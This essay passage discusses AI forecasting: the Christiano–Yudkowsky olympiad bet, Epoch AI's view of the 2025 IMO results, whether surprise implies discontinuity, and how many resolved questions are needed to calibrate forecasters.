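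Christiano had also given less than a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those olympiads. He said in advance that he would change his mind less if an AI could win gold in only some years and didn't solve the hardest problem. In 2025, neither model solved the hardest problem.

The olympiad medal was less of an advance than it appeared, according to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025). Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of olympiad problems, with 50 meaning "brutal". The models solved five problems rated between 5 and 25, but not the sixth, which was rated 50. An earlier Google system, AlphaProof, had solved a 40 at the 2024 olympiad, and another had solved a 30 from an American competition by May 2025.

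Only one other olympiad since 2000 had as many as five problems rated 25 or lower for difficulty. With a more typical set, the same models might have missed gold. Christiano had worried that an AI with four yearly attempts could get lucky with the problems.

Epoch AI thinks the real achievement was reliability. Each model had one submission and wrote five proofs without a logical gap, in a subject where computers can't check proofs written in ordinary language.

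This doesn't justify Christiano's 8% forecast, because Epoch AI compared the gold-medal models with systems from the previous year or so, while Christiano was forecasting from 2021. If AI could already solve most of these problems by early 2025, then most of the progress he had thought unlikely happened before the olympiad.

### Does faster than expected mean discontinuous?

A result can surprise forecasters without being a discontinuity, because a discontinuity is a departure from an earlier trend. The MATH benchmark was new in 2021, so there was hardly any trend for AI results to depart from.

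Forecast errors that grow each year suggest that forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, while an error that appears and then stays constant suggests a sudden jump. Suppose AI scores 10% on a test and forecasters expect it to gain 10 percentage points a year. If it gains 20 a year instead, their forecasts will be too low by 10 points after one year, 20 after two and 30 after three. If it makes one unexpected jump of 20 points in the first year and otherwise improves as expected, their forecasts will be too low by 20 points every year.

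Real results are harder to interpret because benchmark scores level off as they approach 100%, which shrinks forecast errors, and yearly measurements hide any jumps within a year. Steinhardt's first-year result therefore shows that forecasters underestimated progress, but not whether that progress came in a sudden jump.

The olympiad question has a similar flaw, because a medal turns a range of scores into a yes or no. AlphaProof solved four of six problems in 2024, and the language models solved five in 2025. That one extra problem settled the bet, even though all five were easier than the hardest one AlphaProof had solved.

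Yudkowsky's win is therefore evidence that Christiano underestimated how soon AI would do well at mathematics. It is much weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's view that general ability can arrive in a jump, because progress could have been smooth but faster than Christiano expected.

The surprises do support claims of sudden progress in one sense, that people can fail to see a development coming. Specialists and skilled forecasters both expected AI to win olympiad gold years later than it did. Even a smooth acceleration in AI research could surprise them in the same way.

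### What a track record can calibrate

A forecaster needs many resolved questions to find out whether their probabilities are accurate. Suppose the true chance of each event is 16%, and one forecaster always says 16% while another always says 8%. Each question provides an average of only about 0.05 bits of evidence in favour of the first forecaster, so it would take about 87 independent questions to build up odds of 20 to 1. The olympiad bet was only one question, though its outcome happened to be the more informative of the two possible ones.

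Organisers can ask dozens of short-range AI questions each year about test scores, prices and product releases. They can also compare the forecasts with a simple extrapolation of the trend, the kind of baseline that Muehlhauser found missing from the old studies.

Skill at longer ranges is much less certain. Muehlhauser notes that most questions in the Good Judgment Project, the best-known study of superforecasters, were about events only one to six months ahead. An earlier project asked experts about events up to 25 years ahead, but its main results, published in 2005, mostly covered forecasts of one to five years. Accuracy declined towards chance at the five-year range, though less than Muehlhauser had assumed.

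A list of failed forecasts also makes people who expected human-level AI soon look worse than people who expected it late, regardless of who turns out to be closer. A prediction that it would arrive by 1990 has already failed, but a prediction of 2060 can't be shown to be too early until then.

Forecasts about takeoff can't be scored until takeoff happens, so until then forecasters don't even have a list of failures to help them adjust. Lifland gives a 30% chance that AI will go from automated coding to superintelligence in under a year. If it does, he will score about 1.6 bits more on a logarithmic scoring rule than a sceptic who said 10%. If it takes longer, the sceptic will score about 0.4 bits more. Neither result would show that 30% was the right probability.
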